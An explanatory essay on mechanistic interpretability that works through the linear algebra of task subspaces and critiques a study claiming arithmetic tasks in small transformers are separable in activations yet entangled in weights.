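# Orthogonal task subspaces in shared networks: why circuits separable in activations can be entangled in weights

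## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

A neural network that learns several tasks at once has to hold the information for all of them in the same layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, want to know whether a network keeps its tasks apart, and the answer seems to depend on where they look. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to add two numbers, multiply them and sum their squares, in each case keeping only the remainder after division by 97. Removing the ten directions to which the loss on addition was most sensitive cut accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and left accuracy on the other two operations within 1% of its previous level. Yet every weight matrix seemed to contribute to all three operations, and Xu reports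 that no standard way of splitting the matrices into simpler pieces isolates any one operation. Xu calls this combination of separable tasks and shared matrices a "separability paradox".

Linear algebra allows circuits to be separate in activations but entangled in weights. How surprising this is depends on what "separate" means for activations and for weights, which requires some definitions.

### Activations, weights and the shared trunk

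A network turns its input into a list of numbers, then repeatedly turns that list into another until it produces an answer. Each intermediate list is an activation vector. In Xu's smallest model the lists have 128 entries, so an activation vector is a point in a 128-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed once training has set them. Most weights are entries in weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix W turns an activation vector a into a new vector Wa. Each entry of Wa is a weighted sum of the entries of a, using the weights in one row of W. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns (2, 3) into (2, 5).

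*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a complication that transformers add. A transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the input, and an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Each module adds its output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the starting vector for the input plus everything the modules have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling along the way. Because modules take their input from this stream and add their output to it, a weight matrix is commonly said to *read* some directions and *write* others. Two tasks can be separate on one side of a matrix, read or write, while they overlap on the other.

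In Xu's models the input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 96. A table gives each number a starting vector, and then come two or four transformer layers that all three tasks use. These layers are the shared trunk. On top of it sit three task heads, each a single matrix that turns the trunk's final vector into 97 scores, one for each possible answer. Feed in 50 and 60, and the correct answers are 13 for the sum, 90 for the product and 86 for the sum of squares. The network has to produce all three every time, from the same 128 numbers, because no part of the input says which operation is wanted. Tasks of this kind are parallel tasks. (If the input did name the operation, they would be selected tasks, and the network could in principle put the same directions to different uses on different inputs.)

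### Subspaces and the angles between them

A subspace is the set of all vectors one can make by scaling a few starting vectors and adding them. In a room with the origin in one corner, the plane of the floor is a two-dimensional subspace, built from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the line along the vertical edge in that corner is a one-dimensional subspace. A task's activation subspace at a layer is the set of directions in that layer's activation space that carry the information the task uses.

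Projecting a vector onto a subspace gives the nearest point in that subspace. For example, the projection of (3, 4, 5) onto the floor, where the third coordinate is zero, is (3, 4, 0). Subtracting this projection from the original vector leaves (0, 0, 5), which is called projecting out the floor. Ablating directions usually means projecting out a chosen subspace and then checking which tasks get worse.

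Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is zero. Two subspaces are orthogonal when *every* vector in one is orthogonal to *every* vector in the other. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of "at right angles". A room's floor is orthogonal to the vertical edge where two walls meet, but it isn't orthogonal to a wall in this sense, because the two share the line where they meet. Two planes need at least four dimensions to be orthogonal. More generally, the dimensions of mutually orthogonal subspaces can't add up to more than the dimension of the whole space, so three tasks with equally large orthogonal subspaces in a layer of width 128 could have at most 42 dimensions each.

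Principal angles describe the cases in between. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between directions at right angles to those already chosen from the same subspace, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. For the floor and the wall, the angles are 0° (the shared line) and 90°. For the floor and a ramp that rises from one edge of it at 30°, they are 0° and 30°. The subspace overlap is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. It is 0.5 for the floor and the wall and 0.875 for the floor and the ramp.

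Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. Two random vectors with d entries have a cosine of roughly 1/√d in size, which is about 0.09 when d is 128 and shrinks as d grows. So a small cosine is not by itself evidence that training pushed two vectors apart. In a companion study, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) reports that the weights of the three task heads have pairwise cosines between −0.01 and 0.008, and takes this to confirm that the tasks learn geometrically separate readouts. But each head has 97 × 128 = 12,416 entries, so two random heads would typically have a cosine of about ±0.009.

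### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace it can write to. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) maps (x, y) to (x + 2y) times (1, 2), so all its outputs lie on one line and its rank is 1. It also reads only the direction (1, 2), so an input at right angles to that direction, such as (2, −1), gives zero. Every rank-one matrix likewise has one direction it reads, one it writes to, and a strength.

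Singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix as a sum of such rank-one parts, chosen so that all the read directions are mutually orthogonal and all the write directions are too. The strengths are the singular values, and by convention the largest comes first. The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. (SVD also gives a convenient way to compute principal angles: choose a set of mutually orthogonal unit vectors for each subspace, tabulate all the dot products between the two sets, and the singular values of that table are the cosines.)

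The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) turns (x, y) into (3y, x). Its SVD has a part of strength 3, which maps the second input to the first output, and a part of strength 1, which maps the first input to the second output. Dropping the weaker part is called truncating to rank one. By a classical theorem, the truncated SVD is the closest matrix of its rank to the original, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Here it keeps 90% of the original's sum of squared entries. But if one task needs x and another needs y, truncation makes the first task impossible, because it removes the only part that uses x. The theorem's measure of closeness doesn't account for which entries a task depends on.

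### What counts as a circuit

These tools are meant to find circuits. Here, a circuit is the part of a network's computation that serves one task, but the literature uses the word more loosely. *Circuit* first meant a set of connections between features (internal representations of recognisable concepts). *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) records that later work extended the word to connections between whole components, such as attention heads. Barez and colleagues allow both meanings. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a proposed circuit explains a task if the network still behaves the same way on a dataset of examples after the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. The same paper criticises the usual procedure for returning one circuit per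 dataset, and so assuming that a single mechanism performs the task.

One can define a circuit in activations, as a set of directions that one task uses, or in individual weights, as the matrix entries that the task needs. In an ordinary network the task tends to need many entries, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In models trained with most weights forced to zero, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found circuits roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss. Ablating the few nodes in one of these circuits badly damaged performance on its task. So the entanglement in individual weights is at least partly a result of how people train networks.

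The remaining option is to define a circuit by components of the weights, where a component is a pattern spread over many entries and perhaps over several matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) observes that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts, so any proposed division needs a reason to prefer it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) asks that the components sum to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed on any one input, and that each be simple. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps those three criteria but changes the training method. SVD uses a different criterion, choosing orthogonal directions in order of decreasing singular value without reference to any task.

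These three kinds of marking are easy to mix up. For instance, Xu presents the ablation experiment as evidence of separation in activation space, although the experiment removes directions in weight space.

### Grokking and weight decay

All of Xu's models that matter here grok. Grokking is late generalisation: a network memorises its training examples, goes on failing on unseen examples for a long time, and then, often abruptly, gets them right. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic of this sort. A grokked network is useful to study because it correctly answers pairs of numbers it never saw in training, so it must be computing something rather than just looking answers up. When grokking happens depends heavily on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step (a tenth of a per cent, at Xu's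 learning rate and highest decay), so that a weight stays large only if training keeps pushing it back up. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight decay settings, again with arithmetic modulo 97. None grokked at a decay of 0.01 or less. All ten did at every setting from 0.1 to 1.0, after about 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1.0. Only three did at 2.0, and none at 5.0. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), Kim derives a delay that varies inversely with the decay when the decay is weak. Xu's smallest three-task model shows the same tendency, grokking at about 157,000 steps with a decay of 0.1 and 25,000 with 1.0, and in the companion study models without decay never grokked in the time allowed. But in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), Gning and Dohmatob prove that a much simpler model can grok without decay, and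 that too much decay can keep it from ever reaching the target accuracy.

### Reconstructing and separating

A factorisation, such as SVD, expresses a weight matrix, or all of a network's weights together, as a sum of simpler parts. Its goal might be reconstruction or separation. Reconstruction succeeds if a few of the parts are enough to recover the network's performance. Separation succeeds if removing a single part harms one task and leaves the others intact. Much of the dispute about tasks in shared weights comes from confusing these two goals.

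Suppose a matrix passes two numbers through unchanged, (x, y) to (x, y), and task A needs x while task B needs y. The matrix can be split into a part that carries x and a part that carries y, which separates the tasks. It can also be split along the diagonals. One part then writes the average of x and y into both outputs, and the other writes half their difference, (x − y)/2, into the first output and the negative of that into the second. In both cases the parts add up to the original matrix. But if the second part of the diagonal split is removed, both tasks receive only the average of x and y, which is no use to either. Both splits are valid SVDs of this matrix because its two singular values are equal.

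Xu's results contain a full-size version of the diagonal split. Two to six directions, taken from the path that the weights followed during training, are enough to restore 95% of the original accuracy on every operation, but removing any one of the first three ruins all three operations. The directions therefore reconstruct the network's performance very well without separating the operations at all. Xu tested low-rank SVD only for reconstruction. After truncating the matrices and finding that accuracy did not come back, Xu concluded that no SVD can isolate task-specific structure. That doesn't follow, because a matrix could consist of 128 parts that each served exactly one task, and truncation would still ruin accuracy if the tasks together required all 128.

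## What it means for tasks to have orthogonal activation subspaces

The working definition of a task's subspace, the directions that carry the information the task uses, does not specify how to find those directions. Researchers use four methods, which can give different subspaces for the same task in the same layer. Two tasks may therefore have orthogonal subspaces under one method and heavily overlapping ones under another.

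### Four definitions that can disagree

The *varying directions* of a task are those along which activations differ most across inputs while the network does the task. Researchers usually find them with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks orthogonal directions by how much the activations vary along each. The *decodable directions* are those from which a simple classifier can recover the task's answer. A classifier that only computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries is called a linear probe. The *needed directions* are those whose removal makes the network worse at the task. The *sensitive directions* come from the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the activation vector, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. Each input has its own gradient, so researchers collect gradients over many inputs and keep the directions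 in which they are largest.

All four come apart in a network small enough to check by hand, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use for a related purpose. It takes in a number x and forms the hidden vector h = (x, 0, x). Its readout weights are g = (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, and the network's task is simply to copy its input. Projecting a unit vector v out of h changes the output from g·h to

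g·h − (h·v)(g·v).

A direction is therefore needed only if the activations extend along it *and* the readout puts some weight on it.

| Direction removed | Extent of h along it | Can a probe decode x from it? | Readout weight on it | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | x | yes | 0 | x |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | no | 2 | x |
| (0, 0, 1) | x | yes | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | yes | 1.41 | 0 |

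The first entry of h varies with x, and a probe can decode x from it perfectly, yet removing it has no effect. The second entry has the largest gradient, but removing it also has no effect because it is always zero. The full vector h varies only along (1, 0, 1), while the gradient always lies along (0, 2, 1), and the squared cosine between them is 0.1. So if one researcher represents the task by the direction in which h varies and another uses the gradient direction, they will measure an overlap of only 0.1 even though they are studying the same task.

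Disagreements of this kind also occur in larger networks. Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space*, trained image models to recognise objects, whole people, and faces in good and poor images, all in one activation space. The four tasks were linearly separable in that space, but fewer than 100 principal components, computed from any one task's activations, were enough to perform all the others with almost no loss. Both results can hold because linear separability is a much weaker property than orthogonality, and two clouds of points can be separated along one direction while spreading out along the same hundred.

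### Parallel tasks and selected tasks

Metz and colleagues could compute components for each task because each task came with its own images. These are selected tasks, meaning that the input determines which one applies. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, rely on the same property. In one experiment, a small transformer is given a sequence of rolls and must infer which loaded die produced it. They define a die's task vector as the average activation late in that die's sequences, minus the average over all dice.

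This procedure doesn't work for parallel tasks such as the three operations in Xu's models, because every pair of numbers is an input for all three. The average activation over addition inputs is the same vector as the average over multiplication inputs, and PCA finds the same directions of variation for each task.

One can still group the pairs by their sum and compare the group averages. This finds directions from which the sum can be decoded, but the addition head may not read them. The averages will also differ along directions that encode the product, because the sum restricts which products can occur. For example, pairs that sum to 13 give only 49 of the 97 possible products.

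*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) presents a method that uses activations alone. It rotates the activation space and divides it into orthogonal subspaces so that, within each subspace, every activation has a close neighbour. This tends to make the subspaces statistically independent. In a toy model that compresses two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, with at most one feature per group active at a time, the method recovers the two groups almost perfectly. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, Huang and Hahn tested whether known pieces of information were concentrated in one subspace or spread over many. On a scale where higher means more concentrated, their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the better of two PCA baselines and 0.21 for a random rotation. The method might well separate the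 sum from the product, since each takes exactly one value per input. That would show where the activations carry nearly independent information, but a further test would have to show which head uses it.

For parallel tasks, then, the definition has to start from the heads or the losses. Each of the addition head's scores is the dot product of one row of its matrix with the trunk's final vector. The scores stay the same if a change to that vector is orthogonal to every row, and therefore to the head's *row space*, the set of all linear combinations of its rows. (Only differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities, so one can subtract the average row from every row, which leaves at most 96 dimensions.) If two heads have orthogonal row spaces, projecting one head's row space out of the final vector does not change the other head's scores.

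Lower in the trunk, several nonlinear steps separate an activation from the scores, so the task's subspace is defined by the gradient of its loss instead. At the final vector, the two definitions partly agree. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient there is a sum of the head's rows, each weighted by the error in the corresponding predicted probability, so it always lies in the row space. But an input that the network answers correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing, so the largest gradient directions are those in which the network still makes errors, which are not necessarily the ones it relies on most.

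### The read side and the write side

In the copying network, the first layer writes the varying direction (1, 0, 1), and the readout reads the sensitive direction (0, 2, 1). In general, activations vary along the directions that earlier matrices write, and the loss is sensitive to the directions that later matrices read. These directions need not coincide. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that in networks generally, the activations that inputs can produce will usually vary partly in directions that the next matrix ignores.

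The matrix that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0) merges two tasks if task A depends on a and task B depends on b. The tasks use orthogonal directions on the read side but the same direction on the write side, and no later layer can separate them. A second matrix sends a single number a to (a, a), and head A then reads the first copy while head B reads the second. On the read side, the tasks share the only direction. On the write side, whether they are orthogonal depends on the definition. The directions to which the two tasks are sensitive are orthogonal, but the activations vary only along (1, 1), which both tasks share. A claim that a matrix keeps tasks apart therefore needs to specify both the side and the definition.

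### Overlap and its chance level

For two k-dimensional subspaces in a space of d dimensions, let the columns of U and V be mutually orthogonal unit vectors that span each one. The singular values of UᵀV are then the cosines of the principal angles, and since the squared entries of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values,

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k = (sum of the squared entries of UᵀV) / k.

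Suppose that V is random. For each of its k unit basis vectors, the squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. This is true for any set of perpendicular axes, including one whose first k axes span U, so on average a fraction k/d of each vector's squared length falls inside U. Averaging over the k vectors gives an expected overlap of k/d.

For ten directions in a layer of width 128, the overlap expected by chance is 10/128, or 0.078, with a standard deviation of about 0.010. In a layer of width 256, it is 0.039, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.08 at width 128 is therefore typical of two unrelated subspaces, even though it is close to zero. If Xu's subspaces are in activation space, their overlaps of between 0.06 and 0.12 should be compared with these chance levels.

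This baseline assumes that the subspaces could point anywhere in the layer. If all the activations and both subspaces lie within the same 40 of the 128 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 10/40, or 0.25, and an overlap of 0.08 would be evidence that training had separated the tasks. So the right comparison is with random subspaces drawn from the part of the space that the network uses.

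Yan and colleagues acknowledge that near-orthogonality is weak evidence for this reason, and they add two tests. Their model predicts rolls of both dice seen in training and unfamiliar dice. During training, the subspace relevant to unfamiliar dice starts inside the subspace of the familiar task vectors and moves out until the overlap is at chance, a change that random subspaces wouldn't show. They also ablated each subspace in the layers of width 128. Removing the task vectors' subspace eliminated all of the model's gain from context on its main training dice and 12% of the gain on unfamiliar dice. Removing a second subspace eliminated 4% and 96% of these gains, respectively, and removing the same number of random directions eliminated about 3%. They searched for the second subspace only among directions orthogonal to the first, so its orthogonality was assumed, but the selective damage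 is a real finding.

### What a small cosine between heads leaves open

The near-zero cosines between the heads in Xu's companion study are about the size expected by chance. Even cosines of exactly zero wouldn't show that the heads read separate directions. For example, suppose head A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and head B has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Flattened, A is (1, 0, 0, 1) and B is (0, 1, 1, 0), so their dot product is zero. Yet each head reads the whole plane, so their row spaces are identical and the overlap is 1.

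The flattened dot product adds up only the dot products of matching rows, such as the row for "the sum is 13" and the row for "the product is 13". This pairing has no significance for the computation. For the row spaces to be orthogonal, *every* row of A must be orthogonal to *every* row of B. With 97 answers per head, that is 9,409 conditions, and a zero cosine guarantees only that the 97 dot products of matching rows sum to zero.

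The layer's width limits how separate the heads can be. In a layer of width 128, two 96-dimensional row spaces must share at least 96 + 96 − 128 = 64 dimensions. Their overlap is therefore at least 0.67, regardless of the cosine between the flattened weights, while the overlap expected by chance is 0.75. Three heads cannot have mutually orthogonal row spaces if each uses more than a third of the layer's dimensions.

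Trained heads may not use that many dimensions. In principle two are enough for 97 answers, because if the rows are evenly spaced around a circle, the row closest in direction to the activation gets the highest score. Xu reports that the heads keep over 99% accuracy when the change that training made to each is cut to rank 64. Three such changes would need 192 dimensions to be orthogonal, which is more than the smaller models have, but rank 64 is only sufficient, and a much lower rank might be enough. Comparing row spaces also gives equal weight to directions that barely affect a head's output and directions that affect it strongly, so a fair comparison of heads has to take the singular values into account.

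### How ablating a subspace can mislead

Ablation tests what the network needs, but it can remove too little to settle these questions. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, as (y, y), and a probe happens to use the first copy. Projecting out that copy makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read y from the second. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this in every network tested. In a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, ablating the probe's direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, while a probe retrained on the ablated activations still scored 100%. Two tasks can therefore look orthogonal in the copies used by the probes and still share directions in other copies.

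Jiang's remedy is to remove probe directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. In two pretrained models, full removal reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the random subspaces reduced it by less than 3%. The remedy works less well in narrow layers, where removing random directions can also do harm. At width 128, on the bracket task, this happens beyond about 32 directions.

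Ablation can also do damage through directions that the network doesn't normally use, as the last row of the table shows. The vector (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes an entry that the readout ignores with an entry that is always zero. Removing it still changes the output from x to 0, because the removal writes −x/2 into the second entry, which the readout uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They studied it with patching, which replaces the component along v with its value from another input instead of with zero. In GPT-2 Small, they trained a direction in the hidden layer of one MLP block to carry the order of two names in a sentence. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the entire hidden layer made the preference slightly stronger, and patching only the part of the direction that the block's output matrix can read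 reduced it by 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same restriction, so Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to intervene.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", arguing that the test would fail even (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the real path in the copying network. Patching x = 1 with the value 5 along that direction gives 5, but patching along its readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8. However, patching along a subspace requires a unit vector, and if the readable part is rescaled to unit length, the output is 5 and the direction passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because a readout with one output has only one readable direction, so the test can't distinguish the two here. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden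 layer turns one direction into the other. Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about GPT-2, where patching the MLP direction changed the chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a consistent partial shift from one of them still matters.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the copying network the sum is exact. As multiples of the whole effect, (0, 0, 1) contributes +1, (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes +1, and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the rest has an opposing effect, and the best single direction here has 2.08 times the effect of the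 whole vector. Training a subspace to have a large effect tends to find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the subspace to match the whole effect, most of the excess disappeared. Ablation is patching with zeros, so the effect of a subspace chosen for the damage its ablation does can be inflated in the same way.

Cancellation can mislead even without a search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example with readout weights (1, −1, ½, ½), in which the first two activations are always equal, so their contributions to the output cancel. Removing one of them lets the other affect the output.

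The effect of removing a component also depends on the value that replaces it. Projecting it out sets it to zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special status for a network. A component that equals 5 on every input carries no information about any task, but setting it to 0 may disrupt all of them. Replacing it with its average avoids this problem.

Random controls also need care, because a random subspace of k dimensions contains on average only k/d of an activation's squared length, while a subspace picked from the data usually contains much more. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a random subspace had 0.7% of the effect of removing the chosen one. But the chosen subspace also held a much larger share of the activation, as the paper notes, so the comparison can't show that those particular directions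 were special. For this reason, Jiang included random directions with a variance similar to the probe's. Even a well-controlled effect doesn't show that only one task uses a subspace. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) notes that directions found by PCA may carry many other features in superposition.

Finally, the measured damage depends on the metric. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) notes that accuracy can't fall below a floor and is a coarse measure near its ceiling. If the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 10 points and an ablation cuts the lead to 1, accuracy doesn't change. A selectivity index computed from accuracy would then be a perfect 1, even though the supposedly untouched task had lost nine-tenths of its margin. Measuring the loss or the margin would reveal the damage.

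## Measurements of task separation in trained networks

The claim that tasks are separable in activations but entangled in weights rests mainly on one experiment. Xu ran it on three sizes of transformer, each with five strengths of weight decay (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0), for fifteen settings in total. The small model has two layers of width 128 (315,427 weights), the medium model has four layers of width 128 (580,387 weights), and the large model has four layers of width 256 (2,209,059 weights). Xu trained on half of the 97² = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. In every setting, the mean test accuracy over the three operations ended above 97%. Xu reports one number per setting and does not indicate how much it would vary between training runs.

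The three tasks are parallel but related. Since x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, the sum and the product together determine the sum of squares. For example, modulo 97, the sum of 50 and 60 is 13 and their product is 90, so the sum of their squares is 13² − 2 × 90 = −11, or 86. A network could compute the sum of squares this way, and then damage to addition would also damage the sum of squares. The choice of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that they will separate.

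### What the ablation found

For each operation, Xu collects gradients of that operation's loss and computes their covariance matrix. The top eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions along which the gradients vary most. Xu then projects ten of these directions, v₁ to v₁₀, out of what the paper calls the final weight vector. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, the ablated network has the weights

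θ′ = θ − (v₁·θ)v₁ − … − (v₁₀·θ)v₁₀.

The selectivity index is (s − c)/(s + c), where s is the drop in accuracy on the target operation and c is the average drop on the other two. Its average over the three operations is 0.99 in ten of the fifteen settings, 1.00 in four, and 0.97 in the medium model with a decay of 0.2.

At an index of 0.99, the other operations lose only 0.5% as much accuracy as the target, because c/s equals (1 − SI)/(1 + SI), where SI is the index. Xu states the loss only for addition, whose accuracy drops by 10 to 35 percentage points. If addition's index is close to the average, the other two operations lose between 0.05 and 0.18 points, or two to eight of the roughly 4,700 test pairs.

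Xu also removed the addition and multiplication directions together. Performance fell on both operations, but the sum of squares lost less than one point. This result is more informative, because a network that used the shortcut should have done worse on the sum of squares too. Training times in the companion study are also evidence against the shortcut. In one run with a decay of 1.0, Xu found that multiplication reached 90% test accuracy at step 17,900, the sum of squares at step 24,800 and addition at step 30,500. The network could therefore handle unseen sums of squares while it was still unreliable at addition. The order was the same in the other two runs at this decay, although in one of them only 1,600 steps separated the first operation from the last. At a decay of 0.3, one run reached 90% on all three operations at the same checkpoint.

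Ablating the ten directions lowers addition accuracy from about 99% to between 64% and 89%, where guessing would give 1%. Most of what computes addition must therefore survive outside those directions, and the experiment can't show whether it is separate from the other operations.

Xu doesn't report a comparison with random directions either. Ten random directions would contain almost none of the weight vector's length, so a fairer control would move the weights the same distance in a random direction. The distance matters because these networks can be very fragile: in the companion study, scaling the total change from training up or down by 5% cut accuracy to about 1%. This fragility makes it less likely that an edit would spare two operations by accident, but how much less depends on the size of the edit, which Xu doesn't give.

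### Did Xu ablate weights or activations?

As written, Xu's procedure changes the weights, although the conclusion is about activation space. Other passages in the paper fit a change to activations better. Xu describes overlaps "at each layer of the trunk" and directions in the trunk's "representation space", and says in the discussion that gradient-based ablation has low selectivity at the weight level, but gives no figures for a weight-level version. The text doesn't settle whether the procedure changed weights or activations, and answering that would require checking the code repository Xu names.

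If the ablation acts on weights, Xu's own experiment contradicts the other half of the paradox, the general claim that no static factorisation isolates task-specific structure. The ablation splits the weight vector into a part along addition's ten directions and a remainder. Removing the first part harms addition and spares the other two operations, so the split separates addition from them. The split is also static, because it needs only the final weights and the gradients at those weights, not the training history. The narrower claim that SVD doesn't isolate task-specific structure could still be true, because SVD doesn't use information about which loss belongs to which task.

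This split does not reconstruct addition, since the ten directions are not known to compute anything on their own. By contrast, a few of the training-trajectory directions restore all three operations but separate none of them. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) also found that the source of the directions matters in this kind of network. Directions from each of four operations' own gradients were strongly coupled to that operation's features, while directions from the combined training update did worse than random ones.

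Even if Xu did ablate activations, the result would still imply a division of the weights. Removing a unit direction v from the input of a matrix W has the same effect as replacing W with W − Wvvᵀ. The subtracted part, Wvvᵀ, is a rank-one piece of W that acts only on the input's component along v, so if v matters to only one task, the piece also matters only to that task.

A weight-space ablation would have another problem, because the full weight vector includes the task heads, which hold 12% of the weights in the small model. The other two operations don't use the addition head, so any part of an ablated direction that lies in this head can harm addition without affecting them. If all ten directions lay in the addition head, selectivity would be a perfect 1 even if the trunk mixed the operations completely.

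This might explain why the same paper later gives a second, lower range. Xu reports a "trunk-interior" selectivity index of 0.65 to 0.88, but doesn't say how this calculation differs from the one that gave 0.97 to 1.00. If it simply leaves out the heads, the lower range is the relevant one, since the puzzle is about the shared trunk. At these values, the other operations lose between 6% and 21% as much accuracy as the target. If the target loses 20 points, they lose about 1 to 4 points each. The effect is still selective, but the separation is much less complete than the nearly perfect separation the paper's introduction describes.

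### What an overlap of 0.06 to 0.12 shows

Xu also measured the overlap between the gradient subspaces of different operations, averaged over pairs of operations and over layers. Xu reports an overlap below 0.08 in the introduction, but the values in the detailed results range from 0.061 to 0.120 and exceed 0.08 in seven of the fifteen settings.

Whether this overlap is large depends on the number of dimensions in the space, because chance overlap is the number of directions in each subspace divided by the number of dimensions. Xu doesn't define the overlap or state how many directions were used to compute it. The table assumes it is the mean squared cosine and each subspace has ten directions, as in the ablation. The weight counts follow from the model sizes.

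| Where the subspaces lie | Dimensions | Chance overlap | Reported overlap | Reported ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, small and medium models | 128 | 0.078 | 0.061–0.120 | 0.8–1.5 |
| Activations, large model | 256 | 0.039 | 0.062–0.109 | 1.6–2.8 |
| Weights of one layer, small and medium models | 132,480 | 0.000075 | 0.061–0.120 | 800–1,600 |
| Weights of one layer, large model | 527,104 | 0.000019 | 0.062–0.109 | 3,300–5,700 |

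If the overlaps are read as measurements of activations, the subspaces in the small and medium models are about as separate as random ones, and those in the large model overlap more than random ones would. Xu presents the low overlaps as evidence that the tasks occupy distinct directions, but they don't show that training pushed the tasks apart. However, the overlap expected by chance would be higher if the activations used only some of the layer's dimensions.

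If the measurements are read as describing weights, the overlap is hundreds or thousands of times higher than chance. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the sharing, because gradients don't spread evenly over all the weights of a layer. The operations would still have clearly related gradients, though the angles between them would be wide.

The overlap is higher at a decay of 1.0 than at 0.1 in all three model sizes, rising from 0.065 to 0.087 in the small model, from 0.069 to 0.120 in the medium one and from 0.062 to 0.109 in the large one. Stronger decay seems to make the operations share more of the directions they are sensitive to, though with one figure per setting this is only a tendency.

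There is another reason to be careful with overlaps in weight space. Suppose that a matrix W receives the activation a, and let δ be the gradient of a task's loss with respect to the output Wa. The gradient with respect to W is then δaᵀ, the table of all products between an entry of δ and an entry of a. For task A on one input and task B on another, the dot product of the two weight gradients is

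(δ_A·δ_B)(a·a′),

where a and a′ are the activations for the two inputs. (This is for a matrix used at a single position. With two positions, one adds up the terms.) On the *same* input, parallel tasks have the same a, so their weight gradients can be orthogonal only if δ_A and δ_B are. On *different* inputs, the dot product can also be small because a and a′ are nearly orthogonal, whatever the tasks do.

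A task's largest gradients come from the pairs of numbers that the network gets wrong or only just gets right, and these pairs may differ between addition and multiplication. The two operations could therefore use the same directions in the trunk and still have different gradient subspaces, because the network makes mistakes on different inputs for each. One could test for this by splitting the inputs in half, computing addition's gradient subspace from each half, and measuring the overlap between the two. If that overlap is also low, a low overlap between addition and multiplication is little evidence that they use different directions.

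### Gradients of the same task and of different tasks

The companion study runs a similar test, but it compares single gradients rather than subspaces of ten directions. Its models also differ slightly from those in the main study. The heads read the vector at the first of the two input positions instead of the average of the vectors at both, and each training step uses 512 pairs instead of the whole training set. In models trained only on addition and multiplication, Xu measured the cosine between gradients of the same task and between gradients of different tasks.

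With a weight decay of 1.0, the cosine was between 0.77 and 0.84 for the same task and between 0.24 and 0.38 for different tasks. The second range is well below the first, so the operations affect the weights in different ways. But it is also far above the chance level of about 0.002 for two random directions in a network of this size, so part of what improves addition also improves multiplication.

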